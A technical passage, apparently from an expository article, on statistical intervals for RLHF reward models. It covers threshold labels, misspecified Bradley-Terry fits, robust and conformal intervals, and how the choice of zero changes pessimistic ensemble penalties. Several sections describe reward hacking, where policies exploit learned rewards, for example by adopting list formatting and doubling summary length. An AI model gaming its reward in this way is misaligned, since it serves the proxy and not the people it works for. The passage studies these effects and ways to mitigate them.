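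The estimates are less precise when the thresholds are close together, because the second label then adds little to the first. With 100 people, moving the thresholds from −1 and 1 to −0.1 and 0.1 raises the standard error of s from 0.10 to 0.34. Thresholds that nearly every response passes or fails also add little precision.

### Labels borrowed from another model

Most preference datasets have no such labels, so the researchers generated them. They scored every response with either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge (V4-Pro or V4-Flash) that graded six qualities from 1 to 10. They took a weighted average of the judge's grades, giving the most weight to following instructions and factual correctness. They then subtracted the average score over the training set and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so about a quarter of the responses are "bad" and a quarter "good"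 by construction.

In an interval from this model, zero is the scoring source's average score on the training responses, and the unit is that of the source's scoring scale. If a second source gave scores exactly twice as large, all the labels would stay the same, but every r, s and standard error would double.

The Skywork model was also trained on preference pairs, so its scores include their own arbitrary shift c(x) for each prompt. If it scores all poems low, most poems will be labeled bad. The judges' grades refer to a described scale, but they measure how DeepSeek rates responses. Each source also gives a response a single score rather than scores from many people. The network can learn q₁ only from how often similar responses pass the threshold, so part of s may reflect how hard the source's scores are to predict.

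In a simulation with known means and spreads, the model trained with labels recovered both, consistent with the proof. It outperformed the version without labels even when up to 40% of the labels were changed at random. The simulated labels and votes came from the same utilities, but on real data the method has to assume that the people who voted and the model that scored the responses share the same underlying utility.

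The researchers trained on four datasets in which several judges had voted on each pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, whose "voters" are ten reward models. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the smallest, the accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and spread | With Skywork labels | With DeepSeek-V4-Pro labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
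| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

These gains can't come from fixing the zero and the unit, because accuracy depends on neither. The labels must have added information about which responses are better. Some of them came from the Skywork model, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the Skywork labels raised the small model's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points over Bradley-Terry.

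*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every point on a rating scale. Labels of good, normal or bad push that probability into the matching part of the scale. The aim is to produce scores that a developer can compare with an acceptance threshold, which, according to the paper, Bradley-Terry scores don't allow. Adding the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. We should expect changes of about this size from labels that mainly fix the level of the reward scores.

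The two-threshold paper also tests cautious selection. A small language model wrote up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts. One answer per prompt was chosen by a low quantile of its utility distribution, r + Φ⁻¹(q)·s with q below one half, and a larger reward model scored the choice. Lower quantiles led to choices that scored higher. This result doesn't depend on the zero or the unit, because k(x) and c(x) change all the quantiles for a prompt in the same way, without changing their order. It does depend on how the model that estimates r and s divides the spread between the responses, and the threshold labels can help with that division.

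### Ratings and "good enough"

The most direct way to get a level is to ask people for one. Lou and colleagues fit their means and spreads to ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, so a spread of 0.5 is half a rating point. They combine the qualities into one reward using weights that a second network learns from comparisons. The combined reward stays in rating points only if those weights add to 1.

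Ratings also have drawbacks. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk do a variety of tasks both by comparing items and by scoring them. Comparisons were typically faster and less noisy per judgment, but each usually carried less information than a score. Which form gave the smaller error depended on how noisy the comparisons were. Raters may also use different parts of a scale, so a 3 from one person can mean the same as a 4 from another.

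A less demanding option is to ask whether a response is good enough. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) presents three methods for finding the zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. Cattelan notes that any such method needs additional choice experiments or assumptions.

We can treat the verdict "good enough" as a win against an imaginary response that is just acceptable. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) interprets ratings similarly, as comparisons with a fictitious item, and finds settings in which a mix of ratings and comparisons works better than either alone for the same labeling budget. If the imaginary response has reward 0 and the Bradley-Terry noise applies, the reward of a real response is the log odds that a person accepts it. If 84 out of 100 people accept a response, its estimated reward is 1.66, with a 95% interval from 1.12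 to 2.19, or an acceptance rate between 75% and 90%. This interval applies to a single response and has a clear target. On the same scale, the interval from 0.9 to 1.7 around a score of 1.3 would mean that between 71% and 85% of people find the response acceptable.

The unit still depends on an assumption about how noisy the standard is. A verdict against a fixed standard contains the noise of one response, whereas a comparison contains the noise of two. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, a response that is 1 better than the standard passes 84% of the time if the standard is fixed, and 76% if it is as noisy as a response. If people are more lenient about poems than about medical advice, the standard also varies between prompts, which brings back the shift c(x).

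### Stronger preferences and links between prompts

Labels about a pair can help with the unit even though they can't fix the zero. Suppose people also say whether their preference is strong or mild. On two prompts, 84% prefer A, so the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.66 on both, but 50% strongly prefer A on the first prompt and only 31% do on the second. If a preference feels strong once the difference in utility exceeds some fixed amount t, and the noise is normal, the calculation with two thresholds applies again, with 0 and t as the thresholds. The utility gap is then t on the first prompt and two thirds of t on the second. The win rates are equal despite the different gaps because choices on the first prompt were noisier. This works only if "strongly" means the same difference in utility on both prompts.

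Kaufmann and colleagues use indirect signs of strength, such as how quickly a person answered or how many annotators agreed. Their method, ResponseRank, groups comparisons for which the sign should mean the same thing, for example all those by one annotator, and sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It places a dummy entry with a fixed score of 0 at the end. Training then fits the reward gaps to this order. The chance that a comparison with gap g₁ comes first is

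e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + … + 1),

where the 1 belongs to the dummy entry, and the same rule applies to the entries that remain. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(g₁), the Bradley-Terry probability.

The fixed 0 is a gap of zero, meaning no preference, not a reward of zero. Every g is a difference within a prompt, so c(x) cancels as before. But if a group contains comparisons from several prompts, their order connects those prompts' units, since stretching the gaps on one prompt would change where they rank. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. One of the two measures was the correlation between true and predicted gaps, which stays the same if we double every predicted gap, so a high correlation is no evidence that an interval has the right unit.

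To connect the prompts' zeros, people have to compare responses across prompts, for example by judging whether the answer about South Africa serves its user better than the poem serves its own. Cattelan describes the same problem for two separate taste tests of drinks, which researchers can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. For a thousand prompts, 999 well-placed comparisons would link all the zeros and leave one overall constant, which cancels from every difference between rewards.

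Each link needs many votes, and the arrangement of the links affects the standard error between prompts. Suppose 100 people vote on each link and split about 73 to 27, which gives each link a standard error of 0.23. If the links form a chain, the difference between two prompts 100 links apart has a standard error of 2.3. If every prompt is linked to one shared response, the standard error is 0.32 for any two prompts. This assumes that people can make such judgments sensibly, and with the same noise as when they compare two answers to one question.

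### Conformal intervals cover a rating

Conformal prediction builds intervals without assuming a particular shape for the noise. The developer sets aside examples with known scores, finds how wide the model's intervals must be to contain, say, 90% of those scores, and uses that setting for new examples. The guarantee needs only exchangeability, meaning that the new example could equally well have been one of those set aside. The interval covers the score that somebody would record, because the developer checks it only against recorded scores.

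*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward models. Its targets are the helpfulness rating in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. Each rating scale sets its own zero and unit, so the problem that comparisons don't set a zero doesn't arise.

Their network predicts a series of quantiles for the rating, which divide the scale into blocks of equal probability. For each held-out response, they find the smallest number k for which the narrowest run of k neighboring blocks contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a 90% target, they would use the 900th smallest k for every new response. On average over new responses, at least 90% of ratings then fall inside the interval. For the same coverage to hold for each kind of response separately,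 the predicted quantiles must converge to the true ones, and the distribution of ratings for a response must have a single peak.

The width of such an interval includes the variability in raters' scores. If people's ratings of a response range from 2 to 4, a 90% interval stays wide however much training data there is. In this respect, it resembles the spread s rather than a standard error.

Pan and colleagues use the width as if it measured error in the reward. Their setting is group relative policy optimization, a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and measures how far each reward lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. In their example, a padded answer scores 20 and a helpful one 8 in a group that averages 9, so training reinforces the padding and discourages the helpful answer. To prevent this, they multiply each response's advantage by

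V / (V + N),

where N is a noise variance calculated from the width of that response's interval, and V is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average of N.

This calculation treats disagreement among raters as error in the model's score. But the reward in the formula is the predicted median rating, which can be accurate even when individual ratings vary a lot. The variance of the group's rewards therefore doesn't include the noise that the method subtracts from it. The formula for N also divides the full width of the interval by the normal multiplier (1.645 for a 90% interval), when it should divide half the width to get the standard deviation. This makes N four times too large for normally distributed ratings. The weights may still suppress strange responses, but Pan and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies to future work.

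They did test whether predictions with narrow intervals are more accurate. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings, 79% in UltraFeedback's and 98.5% in PKU-SafeRLHF's. A model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a randomly chosen half, explained 36%, 56% and 85%. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning may produce responses unlike those set aside for calibration, which would remove the basis of the guarantee.

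A developer who wants an interval for a gap can run the same procedure on the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. If one person rated both, that person's general leniency cancels out, as c(x) does. With comparisons alone, the developer can calibrate only against votes, so a conformal method can return only the outcomes it can't rule out: A wins, B wins, or either.

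## What the interval targets when no single reward fits the choices

All the intervals for reward gaps so far assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Under that model, any set of comparisons that links two responses leads to the same gap. If the model is false, training still returns a gap and an interval, but both depend on which pairs people compared.

### Three responses that no reward fits

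Suppose a prompt has three responses. A is a long answer, B is the same answer with a small error, and C is a short answer. People choose A over B 90% of the time. They disagree about length, so they choose B over C only 60% of the time. They also choose A over C 60% of the time, because the error matters little to people who want a short answer.

No reward reproduces these three numbers under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds for A over C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. Odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C therefore imply 13.5 to 1 for A over C, or 93%. In the model, near-unanimity implies a large gap in quality, but here people agree only because A and B differ in a single respect.

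With unlimited votes, the fitted gaps would be:

| Pairs compared (equally often) | A − B | B − C | A − C | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.20 | 0.41 | 2.60 | A beats C 93% of the time (actually 60%) |
| A–B and A–C | 2.20 | −1.79 | 0.41 | B beats C 14% of the time (actually 60%) |
| A–C and B–C | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | A beats B 50% of the time (actually 90%) |
| All three | 1.17 | −0.15 | 1.03 | All three are off by 14 points |

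Each row is the best-fitting reward for its set of comparisons. For a single prompt, maximum likelihood with unlimited data minimizes

Σ d(y,y') KL( P(y beats y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')) ),

where d(y,y') is the share of comparisons spent on that pair, and the KL divergence measures how far the predicted chance of a win is from the true one. If some reward makes every term zero, it is the best fit whatever the shares are. Otherwise the errors have to be traded off against each other, and the shares decide which errors cost most. A pair that nobody compared costs nothing, however wrong the prediction.

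More votes narrow the interval without changing what it is centered on. With 100 votes on each pair in the first row, the 95% interval for A − C runs from 1.84 to 3.37, and with 10,000 it runs from 2.53 to 2.68. In the second row, the corresponding intervals are 0.01 to 0.81 and 0.37 to 0.45. Two developers could ask the same population about the same responses and report intervals that are far from overlapping, even if neither made a statistical mistake.

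Neither developer would see a problem in the data. Two reward gaps can always match two win rates exactly, so the model fits perfectly in each of the first three rows. Only a loop of comparisons, such as A–B, B–C and A–C, can contradict the model directly. A typical preference dataset has no loops because it compares each response only once. Even so, a network that computes rewards from shared features may fit some pairs visibly badly.

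### Why the fit depends on the sampling policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this dependence is general. They consider comparisons between two responses from the same policy π, and let the reward take any value for each response. They first show that the best-fitting reward predicts the correct average win rate for every response y against responses drawn from π. If y won more often than predicted, raising its reward would improve the fit.

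Their theorem follows from this. Suppose the fitted reward gives the wrong chance that y beats y'. Let the policy write y' more often and everything else proportionally less often. The average win rate of y then depends more on y', where the old prediction was wrong, so the old reward no longer gives the correct average. The reward fitted to the new comparisons does give the correct average, so at least one of its gaps must differ from the old reward's.

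Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, use the same idea to define a fitted quantity as well specified when its value does not depend on where in the input space the data were collected. A developer can check this by refitting the reward with some pairs weighted more heavily and seeing whether the gap of interest changes. In the example, the check would reveal the problem only if people have compared all three pairs. In the other designs, the reward fits every collected pair exactly, so it stays the best fit under any weights and the gap does not change.

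### Whose preference the pooled reward represents

Raters who are each perfectly consistent can produce choices like those in the example, because the contradiction appears only when a developer pools their votes. Suppose five raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them C, A, B, one ranks them A, C, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. Nine of the ten prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C.

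*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the reward fitted to the pooled choices orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In the example, A averages 75%, C 40% and B 35%, so the reward places C above B, although six of the ten raters prefer B to C.

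The order of B and C also depends on A. If the dataset contains only B and C, B leads by 0.41. If the developer adds A and collects votes on all three pairs, C leads by 0.15. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, adding a response can move the zero point but not the gaps between the other responses' rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled reward orders responses by their average utility across people if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, provided that distribution isn't too unusual. The ten raters don't meet the independence condition, because someone who likes long answers tends to favor both A and B. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how much the outcome matters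 to the rater. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward falls for answers that mention it, even though those answers are very valuable to a minority.

Their experiment with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset shows what pooling does to a trained network. Raters judged part of this dataset by helpfulness and part by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on pairs consisting of a safe response and a harmful one that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safety training, was meant to produce. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained on the harmlessness votes did so in 3.7%. The figure for the combined data was 25.1%, which corresponds to neither instruction that the raters had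 received. (The researchers' remedy is to learn a spread of utilities for each response.)

Pooling can also hide a clear majority. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, where two prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If each pair is compared equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons, so all the fitted gaps are zero. More votes would narrow the interval for each gap around zero, even though every pair has a two-thirds majority.

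The difference in average reward between two groups of responses can have the wrong sign. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with two groups of two responses. The average log odds in comparisons between the groups favor the first group, but the best-fitting reward is higher on average for the second.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit raters' choices even when they agree completely about quality, if some are more careful than others. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and half the raters choose with a third of the usual noise while the other half choose with three times the usual noise. The better of two neighboring responses then wins 77% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that the best response beats the worst 92% of the time, but the true figure is 83%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under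 Heterogeneous Human Feedback* allows for such differences between raters in its intervals.

### What robust standard errors repair

The usual covariance of the estimates, H⁻¹/N for N comparisons with average curvature H, also relies on the model. If the model is true, H equals G, the covariance of the gradients that individual comparisons contribute. When the model is false, H and G generally differ, and the large-sample covariance is

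H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / N.

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator and call its standard errors robust. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *Chatbot Arena* for the leaderboard that became Arena. They define a language model's score as the best-fitting Bradley-Terry coefficient, so their intervals don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true.

Suppose people cast 100 votes on each of the three pairs in the example. For A − C, the usual standard error is 0.183 and the robust one is 0.195. For A − B, they are 0.186 and 0.169. Both corrections are below 10%, whereas choosing different pairs moves the best-fitting A − C from 0.41 to 2.60. Robust standard errors make the interval valid for whichever of these values the comparisons target, but they don't ensure that the value describes anyone's preference.

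David Freedman made this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). He argues that the correction hardly matters if the model is nearly right, and that if the model is badly wrong, the parameters are "likely to be meaningless", except perhaps as descriptive statistics. In *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, Gao and Ding (2026) repeat the warning and say that researchers must first check that the target has a meaningful interpretation.

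The robust standard error is correct in large samples if the pairs people see are drawn at random, but it tends to be too large if the developer fixes the pairs in advance. With exactly 100 votes assigned to each pair, the standard error for A − C would be 0.187 instead of 0.195. The difference arises because random draws change the mix of pairs from one dataset to the next, which shifts the best-fitting value slightly. This extra variability would vanish if the model were true.

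Correcting for votes that aren't independent matters more. Suppose a developer samples the ten raters from a larger population, and each rater votes on A against C 100 times without ever changing their vote. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gives a win rate of 60% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But the votes come from only ten people, so the correct standard error is about 15 points. *CoArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that operate computers, handles this by grouping votes by judge in the sandwich formula. The grouping has to match the source of the dependence. Each task appears only once on *CoArena*, so grouping by task would put every vote in its own group and change nothing.

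### Choosing the target before fitting

A developer can also choose which aggregate to estimate instead of letting the mix of pairs determine it. Chatbot Arena's sampling favors pairs where another vote would narrow the intervals most. To keep this from changing the target, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, so a vote on a pair sampled three times as often counts a third as much. The scores then target the best fit to a uniform distribution over pairs. This target doesn't depend on the sampling rule, though it still depends on which models are on the leaderboard.

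*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines the target directly from the choice probabilities. The target can be the Borda count or the average of the log odds across all pairs, which matches the Bradley-Terry rewards if that model is true. In the example, the log-odds average gives A − C = 1.14 and B − C = −0.33, while maximum likelihood on all three pairs gives 1.03 and −0.15, so two reasonable summaries of the same preferences disagree. The method estimates the win probabilities with any machine-learning model, then corrects the bias that errors in those estimates cause. It requires every pair to have some chance of receiving a vote on every kind of prompt. Leaderboard operators can ensure this for a fixed list of language models, but a developer can't ensure it for all the responses a policy might write.

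Choosing pairs based on earlier votes creates a further difficulty, because the comparisons are no longer independent draws. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses the similar problem of an algorithm that picks actions based on past outcomes. Its targets include the best linear approximation to the true rewards, which need not be linear. Its methods are for numerical outcomes, so a developer would have to adapt them to comparisons.

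### When optimization changes the opponents

A best-fitting reward may still be good enough for the decision at hand. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and A does rank first in three of the four designs. That supports choosing A more than it supports an interval for A's lead, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the lead as well as its sign.

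The first result of Munos and colleagues is a better defense. If the reference policy wrote both responses in every comparison, the best-fitting reward gives each response's correct win rate against that policy. It therefore also gives the correct win rate for any new policy that chooses among the same responses. In the example, if the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, A beats a random response from it 67% of the time, counting a tie with itself as half a win. The fitted reward also predicts 67%, even though its predicted win rate is wrong for every individual pair.

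But optimization mostly removes the opponents for which this holds. Suppose C is the answer users currently get, and the developer compares A and B only with C. A and B both get a fitted reward 0.41 above C's. Starting from a policy that writes all three equally often, optimization with β = 0.1 produces one that writes A and B 49.6% of the time each and C 0.9% of the time. The gap between A and B is now the one that matters, because 90% of people would prefer A to B. With 10,000 votes on each compared pair, the developer's 95% interval for that gap is 0 ± 0.06.

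If the developer then collects comparisons between responses from the new policy and fits the reward again, A − B rises to 2.15 and A − C rises from 0.41 to 1.61, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A check for unfamiliar text would not have found the problem, because every response the new policy writes was in the original data. The comparison between those responses was missing, and the Bradley-Terry model inferred it wrongly.

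Munos and colleagues conclude from theory, not measurement, that developers who alternate between collecting votes and optimizing must relearn the reward in each round. They propose instead learning a preference model, which evaluates both responses together. Given enough data on each pair, it would learn the example's 90%, 60% and 60%, regardless of how often each pair appeared.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes a drawback of this flexibility. When a single reward does fit the choices, a reward model can pool evidence from all the comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference model must learn each pair separately. If people compare nine equally good responses in all 36 pairs, with the same number of votes on each pair, estimating the reward gap between two responses from their own votes alone gives 4.5 times the variance of the fitted reward gap.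 The preference model's larger errors also give a policy more to exploit during optimization.

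## Why a lower bound on a single response depends on the zero

A policy trained to maximize a learned reward favors responses that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while text quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. Pessimistic optimization tries to avoid this by scoring each response below its estimated reward, and further below when the estimate is less certain. But how certain a single response's estimate looks depends on where the developer sets zero, so that choice can change which response scores highest.

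### Three zeros, three choices

The usual pessimistic rules replace a response's reward with its lowest score in the ensemble, with μ − λσ², or with μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores and λ and k set the size of the penalty. A lower confidence bound has the same form as μ − kσ, but uses a standard error instead of the ensemble's spread. All these rules score one response at a time, and large differences in level between members distort them. Centering each member's scores removes those differences, but a developer can center on any response or any average, and that choice can change which response the rules pick.

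Suppose four reward models score three responses to a prompt:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Model 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model 4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The errors are uncorrelated and have the same variances as in the earlier example with three responses. (The variances here divide by the number of models, as in the formula that Coste and colleagues use.) Centering on A means subtracting each model's score for A from all of that model's scores. If we then subtract one standard deviation from each mean, the lower bounds are:

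| Zero point | A | B | C | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.04 | −0.21 | A |
| B | −0.24 | 0 | −0.31 | B |
| C | −0.81 | −0.71 | 0 | C |
| Average of A, B and C | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 | C |
| Average of A and B | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.25 | B |

When A, B or C is at zero, the rule picks that response. In every row, though, B leads A by 0.10 ± 0.14, C leads A by 0.30 ± 0.51, and C leads B by 0.20 ± 0.51. The worst-member rule makes the same choices in all five rows.

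The response at zero has no penalty, because its difference from itself is zero in every model. Another response has a higher lower bound only if it leads the response at zero by more than one standard deviation of the gap, and here none does. A larger multiplier k increases the advantage of the response at zero.

Putting zero at an average avoids singling out one response, but the two averages in the table still lead to different choices. With zero at the average of all three, the choice is C, the response with the least certain reward, because subtracting that average puts part of C's error into the rewards of A and B.

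### Why moving the zero changes the order

If s is the quantity that we subtract from every score, the new variance of a response is

Var(r(x,y) − s) = Var r(x,y) − 2 Cov(r(x,y), s) + Var s.

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, but the covariance differs between responses. When we move the zero from A to C, A's variance rises from 0 to 0.26 and B's from 0.02 to 0.26, while C's falls from 0.26 to 0.

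For two responses y and y', the difference between the variances is

Var(r(x,y) − s) − Var(r(x,y') − s) = 2 Cov(r(x,y) − r(x,y'), m − s),

where m is the midpoint of the two rewards. The variance of the gap itself appears nowhere in this formula. What decides which response gets the larger penalty is whether the gap tends to be large when the midpoint is far above the zero. If the zero is the midpoint, both responses get the same penalty, however little anyone knows about the gap. A training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero does roughly this to the pairs it acts on, so pessimism can't help to choose between the two responses in such a pair.

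A random shift is harmless in one case, when the models' levels vary independently of all the gaps between responses and the penalty is on the variance. The shift then adds the same amount to every response's variance, so it subtracts the same amount from every score for the prompt. The best of n and the optimal policy stay the same.

A penalty on the standard deviation doesn't have this property. Without further centering, the mean minus one standard deviation in the example is −0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so B scores highest. If an independent shift with a standard deviation of 1 raises the variances to 1.01, 1.01 and 1.25, the scores become −1.00, −0.90 and −0.82, and C scores highest. Because of the square root, the shift reduces the difference between B's and C's penalties from 0.4 to about 0.11. With the variance penalty at λ = 2, B scores highest both times.

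Small ensembles rarely meet the condition, even when the underlying shifts are independent. Among five models, two unrelated quantities typically have a sample correlation of around ±0.5, so a large shift will correlate with some of the gaps by chance. Moving the zero from A to C doesn't meet the condition either, because it adds A − C, which is one of the gaps, to every score.

### One formula for the older rules

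Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the older rules from a single principle. They start with a probability distribution p over the reward of a response, which could come from an ensemble or a Bayesian model. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The worst case is

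r̃(x,y) = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which moves weight towards low rewards. A developer then optimizes r̃ instead of the reward.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the adversary faces a larger penalty for changing p, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β falls towards zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. The mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty are therefore special cases of one expression.

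Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, so the developer has no separate λ to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients could differ, and in practice the difference has been large. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 in reinforcement learning runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would give a λ of 50.

The formula handles a change in the reward's unit correctly. Doubling the rewards and β also doubles r̃, whereas a fixed λ would have to be halved. Adding a known constant to every reward adds the same constant to r̃. Even a random shift is harmless if it is independent of the gaps, because the expectation of the exponential then splits into two factors, and the shift's factor is the same for every response to the prompt.

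The formula uses a separate distribution p(r | x,y) for each response, and these distributions change when the zero moves. *A Unifying Lens* doesn't specify where the zero should be. It mentions a shift, by a fixed constant, only in deriving an optimistic counterpart of the formula, where the highest possible reward has to be zero.

With β = 0.25, the normal formula subtracts twice the variance. The table below gives the effective rewards for the three responses and how often the optimal policy writes each one if the reference policy writes them equally often.

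| Zero point | Effective rewards of A, B, C | Share of A, B, C under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.06, −0.22 | 37%, 47%, 15% |
| B | −0.14, 0, −0.32 | 31%, 54%, 15% |
| C | −0.82, −0.72, 0 | 3%, 5%, 91% |
| Average of A, B and C | −0.20, −0.10, −0.06 | 24%, 35%, 41% |
| No penalty | 0, 0.10, 0.30 | 17%, 26%, 57% |

The best response is B when A or B is set to zero, and C when C is set to zero. Below β = 0.1, whichever of the three responses is set to zero is chosen, as happened when we subtracted one standard deviation. At β = 0.25, applying the exact formula to the four models' scores gives the same choices as the normal approximation.

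The third row is a concern if the penalty is meant to make a policy cautious. C has by far the least certain reward, yet the pessimistic policy writes it 91% of the time, compared with 57% for an ordinary policy.

This can happen because the adversary can choose a different distribution for each response, and those distributions need not agree on how the three responses compare. When C's reward is fixed at zero, the adversary lowers A's bound by choosing a distribution in which A is much worse than C. C's reward is zero under every distribution, so its bound doesn't reflect the possibility that C is much worse than A. When A's reward is fixed at zero instead, uncertainty about how A and C compare lowers only C's bound.

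Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. They warn that the variance estimated from a small ensemble is imprecise, with a relative error of about 71% for five members, and that the penalty is only useful if the variance tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. They suggest the variance penalty has worked in earlier experiments because the distribution of scores in real ensembles is fairly symmetric, with a single peak.

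### The early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a large reward model replaces human judgment. This 7-billion-parameter "gold" model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices. In some runs, they first reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement among people. They then used each ensemble either to select the best of up to 12,500 responses or to train a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

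In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with the reversed labels. Selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, unlike selecting by either of the two pessimistic rules. In PPO, the pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

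The conference version of the paper also reports how often each ensemble's final responses had a higher gold score than those of the single models. With 25% of labels reversed, the win rates were:

| Method and size of reward models | Mean | Worst member | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
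| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

Gaps in mean reward don't depend on the members' zeros, so the choice of zero can't affect the benefit shown in the first column. In best-of-n selection, this benefit accounts for most of the advantage over a single model. In PPO, the penalties seem to have made a real difference, adding between 2 and 8 points.

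Coste and colleagues do not describe centering the rewards or specify a zero. They tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty may have kept the policy away from responses whose relative quality was uncertain, or from text on which the members' overall score levels diverge.

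Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences collected from people and reached a less favorable conclusion. Their zero lies near the midpoint of the compared pairs because training penalizes the sum of the two rewards. The differences between rules were generally small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation did slightly better only for smaller reward models on the summarization task.

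How the members differed mattered more. Selection by the mean won 87.3% of comparisons with the starting policy when the five models shared one pretraining run and differed only in later training, and 90% when they came from separate pretraining runs.

Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all its members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were. Summaries doubled in length. No choice of zero would have prevented this. If all the members overrate lists by the same amount, the interval for the gap between a list and a paragraph is as misleadingly narrow as the interval for either one.

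### Penalties on the policy and on overlap

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, put the uncertainty into the KL penalty instead of the reward. Moving probability towards a response costs more when the variance σ²(x,y) of its reward is large. They assume that the errors of different responses are independent, which rules out a shared error in the level. They state no zero, and give the optimal policy as

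π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y) / (β σ²(x,y)) ).

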